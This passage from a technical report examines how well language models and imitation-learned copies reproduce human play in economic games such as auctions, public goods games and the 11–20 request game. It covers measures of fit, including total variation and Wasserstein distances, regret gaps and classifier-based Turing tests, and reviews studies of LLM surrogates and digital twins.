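|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| Contributed | 0.82 |
| Contributed, contributed | 0.89 |
| Did not, then contributed | 0.50 |

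A copy that sees only its last choice would use 0.82 in both of the last two rows. The researcher can either show each copy its whole history or assign it a fixed type before the first round. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods can produce the same results. A language model that starts afresh each round and receives only the latest group total has neither a type nor a memory, so it can't reproduce persistent differences between people, even if its average is accurate.

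A copy also needs information about what the rest of the group is doing. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, studied very large crowds subject to random shocks. In their simplest game, each member chooses between two places and does worse the more crowded its place is. The policies they copied came from a computed equilibrium, not from people. A copy that received information about the crowd reproduced the original responses. A copy that received only its own position learned the average response and repeated it however crowded the place was. In the public goods game, a copy of a conditional cooperator with the same defect would give a middling amount whatever the others did.

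### Errors that copies share

Copies of a single model tend to make the same mistakes, so much of the error remains after averaging. If their errors were independent, bids that were too high would offset bids that were too low, and the results could be far better than the bound.

Suppose each simulated bid is off by some amount that varies from auction to auction with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two copies in the same auction have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in the average of $k$ bids is then, as *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) derives for groups of language models,

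$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho].$$

With $\sigma = £20$ and independent errors, the standard deviation of the average's error is £10 for four copies and £2 for a hundred. With $\rho = 0.5$, it is £15.80 for four and £14.20 for a hundred, and adding more copies never brings it below about £14.10. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for AI agents that extract information from a common source, and notes that varying the prompts does not remove an error all the agents share.

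*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in small models' estimates of quantities that call for an informed guess. Within one model, repeated answers to a question scattered almost independently around that model's average answer, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But across 105 pairs of models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. Averaging 15 models did not reduce the shared error, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four. The correlations may differ for larger models or for bids rather than estimates, but these results show that independent random draws do not guarantee independent errors.

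Agreement between several models, even from different families, is weak evidence that they match people, so mixing models helps less than one might expect. In multiple-choice tests, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, more so if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. The 2026 estimation study, however, found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites work by Zerhoudi on six survey simulators, in which agreement between models could hide shared errors. Those errors cancelled out when a researcher compared two groups that they affected equally. Simulation B in the previous section picked the right mechanism for the same reason, although all its welfare figures were far too low.

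A more unusual problem arises if copies take into account that they are all the same model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that each advise many players and aim to maximise those players' total payoff. If each model advises players in only one role, such as buyers, the equilibria are the same as without the models. A model that advises players in several roles partly plays against itself, which can change the result. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. When one model advises 90% of players and a second advises the rest, the only equilibrium is for the first model's players to cooperate and the second's to defect. Independent, self-interested players would all defect, as in Osborne's version. A language model prompted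 separately for each player isn't designed to have such a common goal. But if it reasons that its opponents will think exactly as it does, it could cooperate for a reason that people don't have.

### Outcomes that depend on one participant

Copies can match people's average action and still produce the wrong outcome when the outcome depends on extreme actions. Suppose people bid £80 or £120 with equal probability in a second-price auction, and every copy bids £100. With four bidders, the average price among people is £107.50, because two or more of them usually bid £120. With ten bidders, it is about £119.60. The price among copies is £100 in both cases, so the error grows from £7.50 to about £19.60. This matters in practice because simulated participants often vary less than people.

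The reverse can happen in games such as the weakest-link game, where a group's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose people always choose an effort of 80, and copies choose 0 one time in fifty and 80 otherwise. The average effort falls only from 80 to 78.4, but the lowest effort is 0 in about 8% of groups of four and 33% of groups of twenty. Shared errors would do less damage here than independent ones, because if all the copies in a group slipped at the same time, the lowest effort would be 0 in only 2% of groups, whatever their size.

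The tolerance for error in simulated bids or efforts therefore depends on the rule that uses them. If the rule takes an average, the main danger is an error that all the simulated participants share. If it takes the minimum, independent errors can be worse. If it uses the second-highest bid, the upper part of the distribution must be accurate, and with many bidders the lower part hardly matters.

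### The right outcomes with the wrong incentives

Copies can also match everything that happens among people and still respond wrongly to moves that people never make. Suppose two people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Osborne's payoffs, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. They cooperate throughout and get 20 points each. Two copies that cooperate whatever happens produce the same record. But a player can get at most 21 points against one of the people, by defecting only in the last round, and can get 30 against a copy by defecting in every round.

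This is harmless if the designer only wants to know what happens when nobody deviates. It matters if the designer is checking whether anyone could profit from manipulating a mechanism, training a bidding program against simulated rivals, or putting copies into a game with real people who may look for weaknesses.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, define two measures that separate these uses. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be player $i$'s expected total payoff when everyone follows policies $\sigma$, and let $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ be the same player's payoff after switching to some deviation $\phi_i$ while the others carry on. Write $\sigma_E$ for the original policies and $\sigma$ for the copies. The value gap is the largest loss that any player suffers when copies replace the originals:

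$$\max_i\,[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)].$$

Regret is the most that any player could gain by deviating, and the regret gap is the increase in regret that the copies cause:

$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\,[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)],\qquad \text{regret gap}=R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma example, the value gap is 0. Regret is 1 among people and 10 among copies, so the regret gap is 9. The value gap counts only losses, so someone testing whether outcomes are the same should also look for gains. Tang and colleagues prove that the two gaps are equal when there is only one player, because nobody else can respond to a deviation.

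Their subject is a program that recommends actions to a group, such as a route planner, and learns from an earlier program that did this well. In their counterexample, two players receive identical payoffs over $H$ steps and choose between actions 1, 2 and 3:

1. At the start, both the original policies and the copies have both players choose action 1. This leads to a path on which nobody earns anything.
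2. If the first player switches to action 2 at the start, the players reach a side situation that never occurs otherwise. There, the originals have both players choose action 3, while the copies have both choose action 1.
3. Suppose the first player chooses action 2 again in the side situation. With the originals, the second player chooses action 3 and the game returns to the path without payoffs. With the copies, the second player chooses action 1, and both players earn 1 point in each of $H-2$ steps.

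Without a deviation, the originals and the copies visit the same situations equally often and take the same actions in them, so the value gap is zero whatever the game's payoffs are. But the first player can gain nothing by deviating from the originals, and can gain $H-2$ points by deviating from the copies, which is 8 points in a ten-step game. More data would not help, because even unlimited records would contain no example of what the originals do in the side situation.

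A small regret gap does not guarantee the right outcomes either. If people all drive on the left and the simulated copies all drive on the right, nobody in either group has a reason to switch. A program that finds an equilibrium may not find the one people play.

### What recorded play leaves out

Tang and colleagues give two conditions under which a copy can learn the right responses to deviations. One is that every situation appears in the records. Imitating recorded actions then keeps the regret gap within a constant multiple of $\epsilon uH/\beta$, where $\epsilon$ is the average imitation error, $u$ is an upper limit on how much a single action can change a player's prospects, and $\beta$ is the share of play spent in the rarest situation. This guarantee is weak because of the division by $\beta$. If a situation accounts for one decision in a thousand, a copy with an average error of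 0.001 can be completely wrong there. Their MALICE method avoids the division by giving more weight to situations that a deviating player would bring about.

The other condition is that the copy's designer can ask what the original would do in situations that never occurred. The BLADES method does this repeatedly for each possible deviation. With people, experimenters can use the strategy method, in which participants state beforehand what they would do in every possible situation. Their answers may differ from what they would really do, but records of ordinary play have no data on situations that never occurred.

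Later work has confirmed that this information is hard to replace. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) constructs a game in which no method can learn even an approximate equilibrium from recorded play alone. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) worked out how many questions their own methods need. If a separate program can calculate each player's best deviation, the number grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain from deviating that the user will accept. Without such a program, it grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-8}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many questions with the program and 256 times as many without it. No experimenter could ask people that many questions for any but the smallest games, so a designer has to choose the few deviations that matter most.

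Simulated traffic has the same weakness. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), driving logs can show whether simulated vehicles interact as real ones did, but not whether they would respond correctly to something new.

Situations that are merely rare also cause trouble, as an experiment with the card game Hanabi shows. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own and help each other with hints. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often each play should fail if players took every hint literally. Players whose plays fail less often than this are probably using shared conventions. Fukushima and Puphal then trained a neural network on 1,700 games to imitate people.

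The copy followed the most common convention, playing a new card right after a hint about its colour, at least as well as people do, and did 60 percentage points better than the literal prediction. It failed at a rarer convention, in which a colour hint about one card means the partner should play another. People do 61 points better than the literal prediction there, while the copy did about 6 points worse than it, although the copy's figure is imprecise. Such plays made up about 1% of the training data. When two copies played each other, they scored zero in every game, although the human games they were trained on averaged about 23 points out of 25.

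More data would probably help. A copy of a game-playing program came much closer to the original as the training data grew from about 1,900 games to 20,000. Fukushima and Puphal tested only simple imitation, and a language model might have learned some Hanabi conventions before it is trained on any game records. But a high overall match is weak evidence that a copy plays accurately in rare situations. In a game with many rounds, small errors can lead copies into situations that are rare or missing in the human records.

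### How far others can exploit a copy

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, asked what a measured imitation error implies about exploitability, the most that any player could gain by deviating. They assume that the originals play an equilibrium. Exploitability is then zero if the originals visit every situation and the copies match both how often each situation arises and what players do in it. Both conditions are necessary. In one of their examples, two players move between three situations. The originals always choose the same action as each other and earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step, while the copies always choose different actions and lose 1 point per step. Each situation comes up a third of the time for both groups, so a test that compared only how often situations arise would find a perfect match.

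When the match is imperfect, even the best case is hard to calculate. Bergerault and colleagues prove that finding the lowest exploitability compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. This holds even when the designer knows the whole game.

The problem becomes much easier if each player has a policy that is best whatever the others do. Exploitability is then at most

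$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. The error $\epsilon$ here is twice the total variation distance. Payoffs in each round lie between −1 and 1. For a single auction with three bidders and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.12. If the game goes on and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 12, out of a maximum possible gain of 20.

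In a second-price auction, the guarantee applies only to copies of bidders who bid their true value. An accurate copy of people who overbid would make the same mistake, so its exploitability should not be zero. The regret gap is the better measure for copies of people because it subtracts what the people themselves could already have gained by deviating.

In very large crowds, one person's deviation has no noticeable effect on the others, so it can't lead them into situations where the copies have never seen the right response. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that, if policies and payoffs change smoothly with the state of the crowd, perfect imitation of the decisions that arise in equilibrium leaves no gain from deviating. When imitation is slightly wrong, the effect depends heavily on how many members are copies. If a single copy joins an otherwise unchanged crowd, its total payoff differs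 from the original's by at most $H^2\delta r_{\max}$, where $H$ is the number of rounds, $\delta$ the imitation error and $r_{\max}$ the largest payoff in one round. If copies replace the whole crowd, each error changes the crowd that all the copies then respond to, and the bound on exploitability contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If that term grew by a factor of 1.5 per round, it would be 58 times as large after ten rounds and more than 3,300 times as large after twenty.

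These are worst cases, and real crowds may behave much better. Lambrecht and Laurière also avoided the exponential term by measuring how far the copied crowd's positions and actions differ from the original's throughout the game, instead of checking each decision separately in the original crowd. Exploitability then grows at most with the square of the number of rounds. For a large market, a designer therefore learns more by letting the copies play whole sessions together than by checking their decisions one at a time against human records.

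## Measuring how well simulated play fits human play

The bounds in the previous section depend on the copy's error per decision, which has to be estimated from records of human play. It helps to measure four things separately: the spread of single actions, the response to what others did, the differences between individuals, and the change over rounds. A single figure would not show where a simulation goes wrong, and a simulation can match human play on one of these measures but fail on the rest. For example, the coin-flipping copies in that section had the right spread of contributions in every round but none of the lasting differences between people.

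### The spread of single actions

In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. A player who ignores the other asks for 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) found that almost everyone stopped after at most three steps. The table gives the choices of the study's 108 participants next to the equilibrium, in which every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average.

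| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

To get the total variation distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$, add up the differences in probability over all actions and halve the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

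If a simulated participant always asks for 17, the most common human choice, its share at 17 is 68 points above the human share, and its shares for all other requests are a combined 68 points below. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.68. This means 68% of people would have to change their request for the two distributions to match.

Total variation distance ignores how far they would have to move. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change that turns one distribution into the other. For whole-number actions it is

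$$W(p,q)=\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares that choose $x$ or less. With a simulation that always asks for 17, everybody has to move to 17. The 30% at 18 move by one shekel, the 4% at 11 move by six, and the average over all participants is 1.34 shekels.

The next table compares four simple policies with the human choices. The last column gives average earnings when two participants with the same policy meet. For two people drawn at random from the human distribution, the figure is 20.3 shekels.

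| Policy | Total variation | Wasserstein (shekels) | Earnings (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 17 | 0.68 | 1.34 | 17.0 |
| Always 20 | 0.94 | 2.90 | 20.0 |
| Random, all requests equally likely | 0.44 | 1.72 | 17.3 |
| Equilibrium | 0.43 | 0.91 | 20.0 |

Always asking for 17 is further from human play than choosing at random is by total variation distance, but closer by Wasserstein distance. Its average request also nearly matches the human average of 17.1. But it earns over three shekels less than people do, because two copies of it never get the bonus, while one player gets it in about 32% of human pairs. Always asking for 20 is the furthest from human play by both distances, but it earns about what people earn.

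Total variation distance suits actions without a natural order, such as votes for candidates, and games like this one, where a one-shekel difference determines who gets the bonus. Wasserstein distance suits bids and contributions when a small error has a small effect. If people all bid £100 and copies all bid £100.01, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is one penny. A designer can't tell from either distance whether the outcome is right, as the earnings column shows.

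### Eight language models in the 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models between February and April 2024. The models included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama. All of the more advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20, which takes one step of reasoning or none, whereas the typical person takes about three. A policy that asks only for 19 or 20 has a total variation distance of at least 0.82 from human play, because 82% of people asked for less. GPT-3.5's requests were more spread out than people's.

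Some models got the rules wrong. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes explained their choice by saying that the bonus went to a player who asked for one shekel more than the other. GPT-3.5 described 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that guaranteed a profit, when the answer is 20. Translating the instructions, or telling the model to play as a human or as a rational player, changed some models' answers. Giving the models the age, income, religion and other details of 143 real Americans did not make their choices more varied.

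Gao and colleagues produced a distribution statistically indistinguishable from the human one in only one attempt, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 108 choices with the same distribution as Arad and Rubinstein's. The model was essentially reproducing the data it was tested on, so the result does not show how it would play a game that has no human data yet. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large body of psychological experiments, gave varied answers but still did not match people.

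Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because it is obscure. The models recited its rules correctly close to 0% of the time, compared with 75% to 100% for the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Models may therefore play famous games like humans partly because their training data describes those games. The eight models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may well have memorised the 11–20 game too, so a fair retest would need a check for memorisation or a new game with the same structure.

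### The noise floor

Two groups of people drawn from the same population also differ by chance, and the average distance between them is the noise floor. For two groups of 108 drawn from a population with the shares in the first table, the noise floor is about 0.13 in total variation distance and about 0.3 shekels in Wasserstein distance. With 20 people in each group, the total variation floor rises to about 0.3.

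A simulation's distance from human play should be compared with this floor, not with zero. Even a perfect copy that played 1,000 times would be about 0.10 from the 108 participants, because they are only a sample. A distance of 0.12 would therefore not indicate a mismatch, while 0.44, the figure for random choice, clearly would. A high floor makes it harder to tell good simulations from poor ones. With 20 people, a good simulation and a fairly poor one can both look like another human group.

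A researcher with one human sample can estimate the floor by splitting the sample at random, but the halves are smaller than the full sample, so the estimate is too high. A second sample from another laboratory is better because it also captures differences in recruitment and in how the experimenters ran the sessions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) could use second samples in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* because each experiment they simulated had at least two human data sets from different teams.

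Gao and colleagues used a significance test based on the same idea. They pooled the human and simulated choices, relabelled them at random 10,000 times, and counted how often the relabelled data showed a gap as large as the real one. For all eight models, this happened less than one time in a thousand. With enough data, the test can detect even a trivial difference, so the size of the distance still matters.

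### Effects that replicate without matching distributions

Researchers often check a simulation by testing whether it reproduces a known experimental effect, which is much easier than matching the distribution of people's answers. Zhang and colleagues ran nine experiments from operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, supply and queues, on 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek and several sizes of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The largest Llama model reproduced 12 of 13 hypothesised effects and GPT-4 reproduced 10. But all 11 models' answers were distributed clearly differently from people's, mostly because they clustered on a few values.

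One of the nine experiments shows that a model can reproduce an effect without closely matching human play. Participants decide how much stock to order before they know demand. The most profitable order is 225 units for a high-margin product and 75 for a low-margin one, and people typically order too little of the first and too much of the second. GPT-4 ordered 184 and 171 units on average, and the largest Llama model ordered 164 and 150. Both models count as having reproduced both effects, but so would a program that always ordered about 150 units regardless of margin. The Wasserstein distances between the models' orders and people's orders give a better idea of the fit. For the high-margin and low-margin products, they were 85 and 56 units for GPT-4, and 47 and 33 units for Llama.

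Zhang and colleagues reduced the distances by raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, and by changing how the model samples its words. The best settings brought one mid-sized Qwen model between 3% and 75% closer to people, depending on the experiment. The best temperature was 1.9 in one experiment and 3.5 or 4.0 in another, and at high temperatures many runs produced no usable answer. They picked the best of 144 combinations by comparing each with the human data, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new data. Without human data for a game, a researcher has no way to choose the settings.

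Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, object that plain distances mix the model's error with sampling noise in the human data, and propose a score that takes the noise into account. For each statistical test in a published study, they turn the human evidence into a probability $\pi_h$ that the effect is real, starting from even odds, and do the same for the simulated evidence to get $\pi_a$. The score is the probability that both point to the same conclusion:

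$$S=\pi_h\pi_a+(1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a).$$

If the probability that the effect exists is 95% based on the human evidence and 90% based on the simulated evidence, the score is 0.86. If the simulated probability is only 5%, the score is about 0.10. If the human study was too small to show whether the effect exists, so that $\pi_h=0.5$, the score is 0.5 whatever the simulation shows, and the model is not penalized for failing to reproduce noise.

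They ran 12 classic studies with ten models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, all from the second half of 2025. They gave each model four kinds of prompt: no description of a participant, an instruction to act as one, demographic details, or a full life story. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details, scored 0.50, and the worst scored 0.13. Even the best score is poor, because under the formula above a simulation whose data never favoured either conclusion would also score 0.5. On the four studies of strategic games, the highest score was 0.53, from a small Mistral model that scored 0.02 on the social psychology studies with the same prompt.

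Demographic details helped nine of the ten models, but life stories made some of them worse again, as did the bare instruction to act as a human participant. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Drawing each answer at random from one of the ten models, a possible way to imitate a varied population, scored only about 0.26. These are mostly the cheaper models of their generation, so the best models of late 2026 could do better, but the results give no reason to expect that size alone would help.

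### The response to what others did

To measure how participants react to each other, which a distribution of single actions does not show, a researcher can sort human and simulated decisions by what the participant had just seen and compare the two distributions within each category. In the public goods game, a simpler summary is the slope from a regression of a participant's contribution on the others' average contribution. A slope of 0.6 means that a participant contributes 0.6 tokens more when the others' average is one token higher.

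*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) measured this slope in several sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. Teo told the model what the others had contributed on average, at 11 values from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked for its own contribution 20 times at each value. Depending on the temperature, the slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion model, and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion model. Human conditional cooperators have slopes of 0.5 to 0.7, so the largest model's slope is close to theirs. But the human range leaves out people who contribute nothing whatever the others do, so a group made up only of copies with the right slope would have no free riders.

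The models did worse in one of the operations experiments, where simulated participants had to draw conclusions from other people's behaviour. Customers see how long the wait for a product is before deciding whether to buy it, and some of them know whether the product is good. When these informed customers are present, people who don't know the quality treat a short wait as a bad sign and a long wait as a good one. None of the 11 models reproduced both effects. The three GPT models bought less after short waits but did not buy more after long ones, while several Llama and Qwen models reproduced only the effect of long waits.

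### Differences between individuals

The simplest check for lasting differences between participants is to compute each participant's average over the whole game and compare the spread of these averages among simulated players with the spread among humans. In the networked prisoner's dilemma, this check showed that simulated players were too alike. It does not require matching simulated players to particular people.

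A stricter check is to compare each copy with the person it stands for. The best evidence comes from surveys with digital twins, language models that are given detailed information about one real person and answer in that person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and gave the twins the same questions as in those studies. The main model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

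The study measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a share of the answer scale's range. If the twin answers 6 and the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, accuracy is 0.83. The study also computed the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants for each outcome.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
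|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only slightly above the 73% that a model gets when it knows nothing about the person, and random answers get 63%. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what 14 demographic facts provided, but they did improve the correlation, so the twins became somewhat better at telling people apart. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't, as when two people rate themselves 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair gets the order right.

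A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people, which is within the range of 1.8% to 10.8% that Ahn and colleagues found with a different method. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, each twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1, whose best correlation under any setting was 0.23.

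For individuals, the noise floor is how consistently people answer the same question twice. An earlier study of the same participants reported that digital twins reached 72% accuracy, or 88% of what people reached when they repeated their own answers, which puts human consistency at about 82%. Dividing by human consistency corrects for the noise in people's answers, but it doesn't show how well a generic answer would have done. A useful report therefore gives both human consistency and the score of a model that knows nothing about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often stayed close to what is typical of the population. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

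This report has no comparable study of bids or contributions, which may be easier or harder to predict than opinions. But the same comparison is easy to make in a game. A copy that knows a person's earlier play should predict that person's later play better than a copy that knows only the population's average.

### The change over rounds

People in public goods games usually begin by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less and less. Teo used human data from 96 people in St. Gallen who played ten rounds in groups of four. Their average contribution, out of 20 tokens, fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo ran the same game with 360 combinations of model size, temperature, prompt wording and other settings. At every model size, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the same small model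 with a competitive prompt, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

This can happen even though the largest model had about the right response to others, because the slope of that response does not alone determine where contributions go. Suppose the group averages 10 tokens and the slope is 0.6. If everyone gives 0.6 times the previous average, contributions fall to 6 and then to 3.6. If everyone gives 6 tokens plus 0.6 times the previous average, they rise to 12 and then to 13.2. A researcher therefore has to check the level of the response as well as its slope, and then let the copies play the whole game.

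The models' distributions of contributions were also far from the human ones in each round. Teo measured this partly with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the share of model contributions and the share of human contributions at or below any given amount. This distance averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 at every size. Total variation distance is never smaller, so it averaged at least 0.40.

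Teo concludes that a language model picks a depth of reasoning that it associates with the type of game and sticks to it. In the beauty contest, the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation, while human guesses averaged about 37 and came in clusters. In the public goods game, the same model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so its play depended on the type of game. But people give somewhat less when they know a round is the last, and the model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature when the prompt announced the last round. Raising the temperature widened the spread around a single depth without adding players who reason more or less deeply. Combining copies with different settings worked better, raising one measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

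The evidence for a fixed depth is good for these models, though it is harder to tell from their choices alone whether they retrieve it from memory. The finding may not hold for newer models. Teo notes that the 25 more recent models in Affonso's study did stop cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end. That is closer to equilibrium but not necessarily to human play, since people reduce their contributions only partly.

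### The Turing tournament

A researcher can check whether anything in the records distinguishes simulated play from human play, without choosing a measure in advance. Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya (2006), in *An initial implementation of the Turing tournament*, organised this as a contest between two kinds of program: emulators, which play a game as people would, and detectors, which receive the rules of the game and a record of play and estimate the probability that the players were human.

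The human records came from three groups of 14 to 16 students, one at the California Institute of Technology and two at Pasadena City College. The students played eight two-player games, each for 50 rounds with the same partner, and saw the partner's choice and both payoffs after every round. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a battle of the sexes, a game of chicken, simple versions of the ultimatum and centipede games, two stag hunts, and the Ochs game, whose only equilibrium requires both players to choose at random. Each emulator produced a record in the same format for every game.

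Most of the emulators were standard models of learning. Cournot best reply chooses the action that would have been best against the partner's last move, while fictitious play chooses the best action against the partner's average play so far. Reinforcement learning repeats actions that have earned high payoffs. Experience-weighted attraction also gives some weight to the payoffs other actions would have earned. The other main entrants were two newer programs, Alg1 and Alg2. Alg1 looked for an outcome that was good for both players, tried to coordinate on it and punished partners who deviated. Alg2 was based on a version of equilibrium with random errors.

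A detector's score is the average logarithm of the probability that it gave to the truth:

$$v=\frac{1}{DJ}\sum_{d,j}\log z_{dj},$$

where $D$ is the number of records for each game, $J$ is the number of games, and $z_{dj}$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer for record $d$ of game $j$. A detector that always answers 50% scores −0.693. One that says 90% scores −0.105 when it is right and −2.303 when it is wrong. With this rule, a detector does best on average by stating its true belief, and a single confident mistake is very costly. The winning emulator is the one that the winning detector most often takes for human.

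The largest differences between people and the learning models were in games where players gain by coordinating. In the battle of the sexes, both players get 3 points if they fail to coordinate. If they succeed, one gets 18 and the other 6, depending on which outcome they choose. People often took turns getting the higher payoff, so both did well. The Caltech students averaged 11.3 points in one role and 10.4 in the other. Fictitious play averaged 10.1 and 13.4, slightly more in total, but its pairs tended to settle on one outcome. Its earnings in the first role had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the Caltech students.

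In the larger stag hunt, the best outcome pays each player 5 points. The three human groups averaged between 4.1 and 5.0 in the first role, and the four learning models averaged between 2.7 and 3.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 8, people averaged 5.2 to 7.5, while fictitious play and Cournot best reply both averaged about 2. Arifovic and colleagues took the learning models' settings from earlier studies and did not fit them to these games, so better-tuned versions might have come closer to the human averages. Most of the models were also not designed for repeated play with the same partner.

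The winning detector, which looked for players who alternated between good outcomes, scored −0.684, barely better than always answering 50%. In the battle of the sexes it scored −0.279, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76% for the right answer. But in four of the eight games it found no useful evidence and answered 50%, and in the smaller stag hunt it scored far worse than a 50% answer would have. In an earlier version of the tournament, where each detector gave one verdict on all eight games together, this detector scored 16.5 out of 18 by looking mainly at one game.

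Alg1 was the winning emulator. In the battle of the sexes, its players took turns perfectly and each earned exactly 12 points, which no human group managed. A careful observer would have found that suspicious, but the detector gave a probability of about 96% that the players were human. Svetlana Pevnitskaya had written both Alg1 and the detector around the same idea, and Arifovic and colleagues warn that an emulator has an advantage when it shares the detector's logic. They ran the tournament only once, as a test of the method.

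### Classifier tests and what a failure to detect means

Today a researcher would usually train the detector instead of writing it by hand. A classifier learns from some of the human and simulated records and then labels others that it has not seen. If half of the new records are human and the classifier is right in a share $A$ of cases, then apart from sampling error

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 2A-1.$$

The best possible classifier reaches equality. In the 11–20 game, if the copies always ask for 17, that classifier labels every 17 "machine" and every other request "human". It is right about all the copies and 68% of the people, or 84% overall, and $2\times0.84-1$ equals the distance of 0.68.

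The classifier should use whole sessions rather than single decisions. With the coin-flipping copies, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy from one round. From one participant's ten rounds, the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time, because a copy, unlike a person in that example, almost never makes the same choice ten times in a row. All records from one group should go into either the training set or the test set, since otherwise the classifier may rely on features of that group instead of differences between human and simulated play.

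If the classifier succeeds, the two kinds of play differ, but the difference may be harmless. Copies that bid £100.01 where people bid £100 are easy to spot but change the price by only a penny. The researcher therefore has to find out what the classifier relied on. Hand-written detectors like those in the tournament make this easier, because each one looks for something specific.

A detector's failure to tell simulated play from human play is limited evidence that the two match, because the result depends on the detector and the amount of data. An accuracy of 50% on 100 records is compatible with a true accuracy of nearly 60%, which would imply a total variation distance of almost 0.2. A better classifier might find a larger difference. The winning detector in the tournament did little better than chance overall, even though some emulators earned less than half as much as people in the prisoner's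 dilemma.

The test must also detect differences in how much choices vary. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had GPT-4 play classic behavioural games in what they called a Turing test. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the model's behaviour was largely indistinguishable from people's, though more altruistic and cooperative. Mei and colleagues compared one choice by the model with one by a randomly drawn person to determine which was more typical of people. In the 11–20 game, a program that always chooses 17 would never lose such a comparison, even though its choices don't vary. It would tie with the 32% of people who also choose 17 and beat everyone else.

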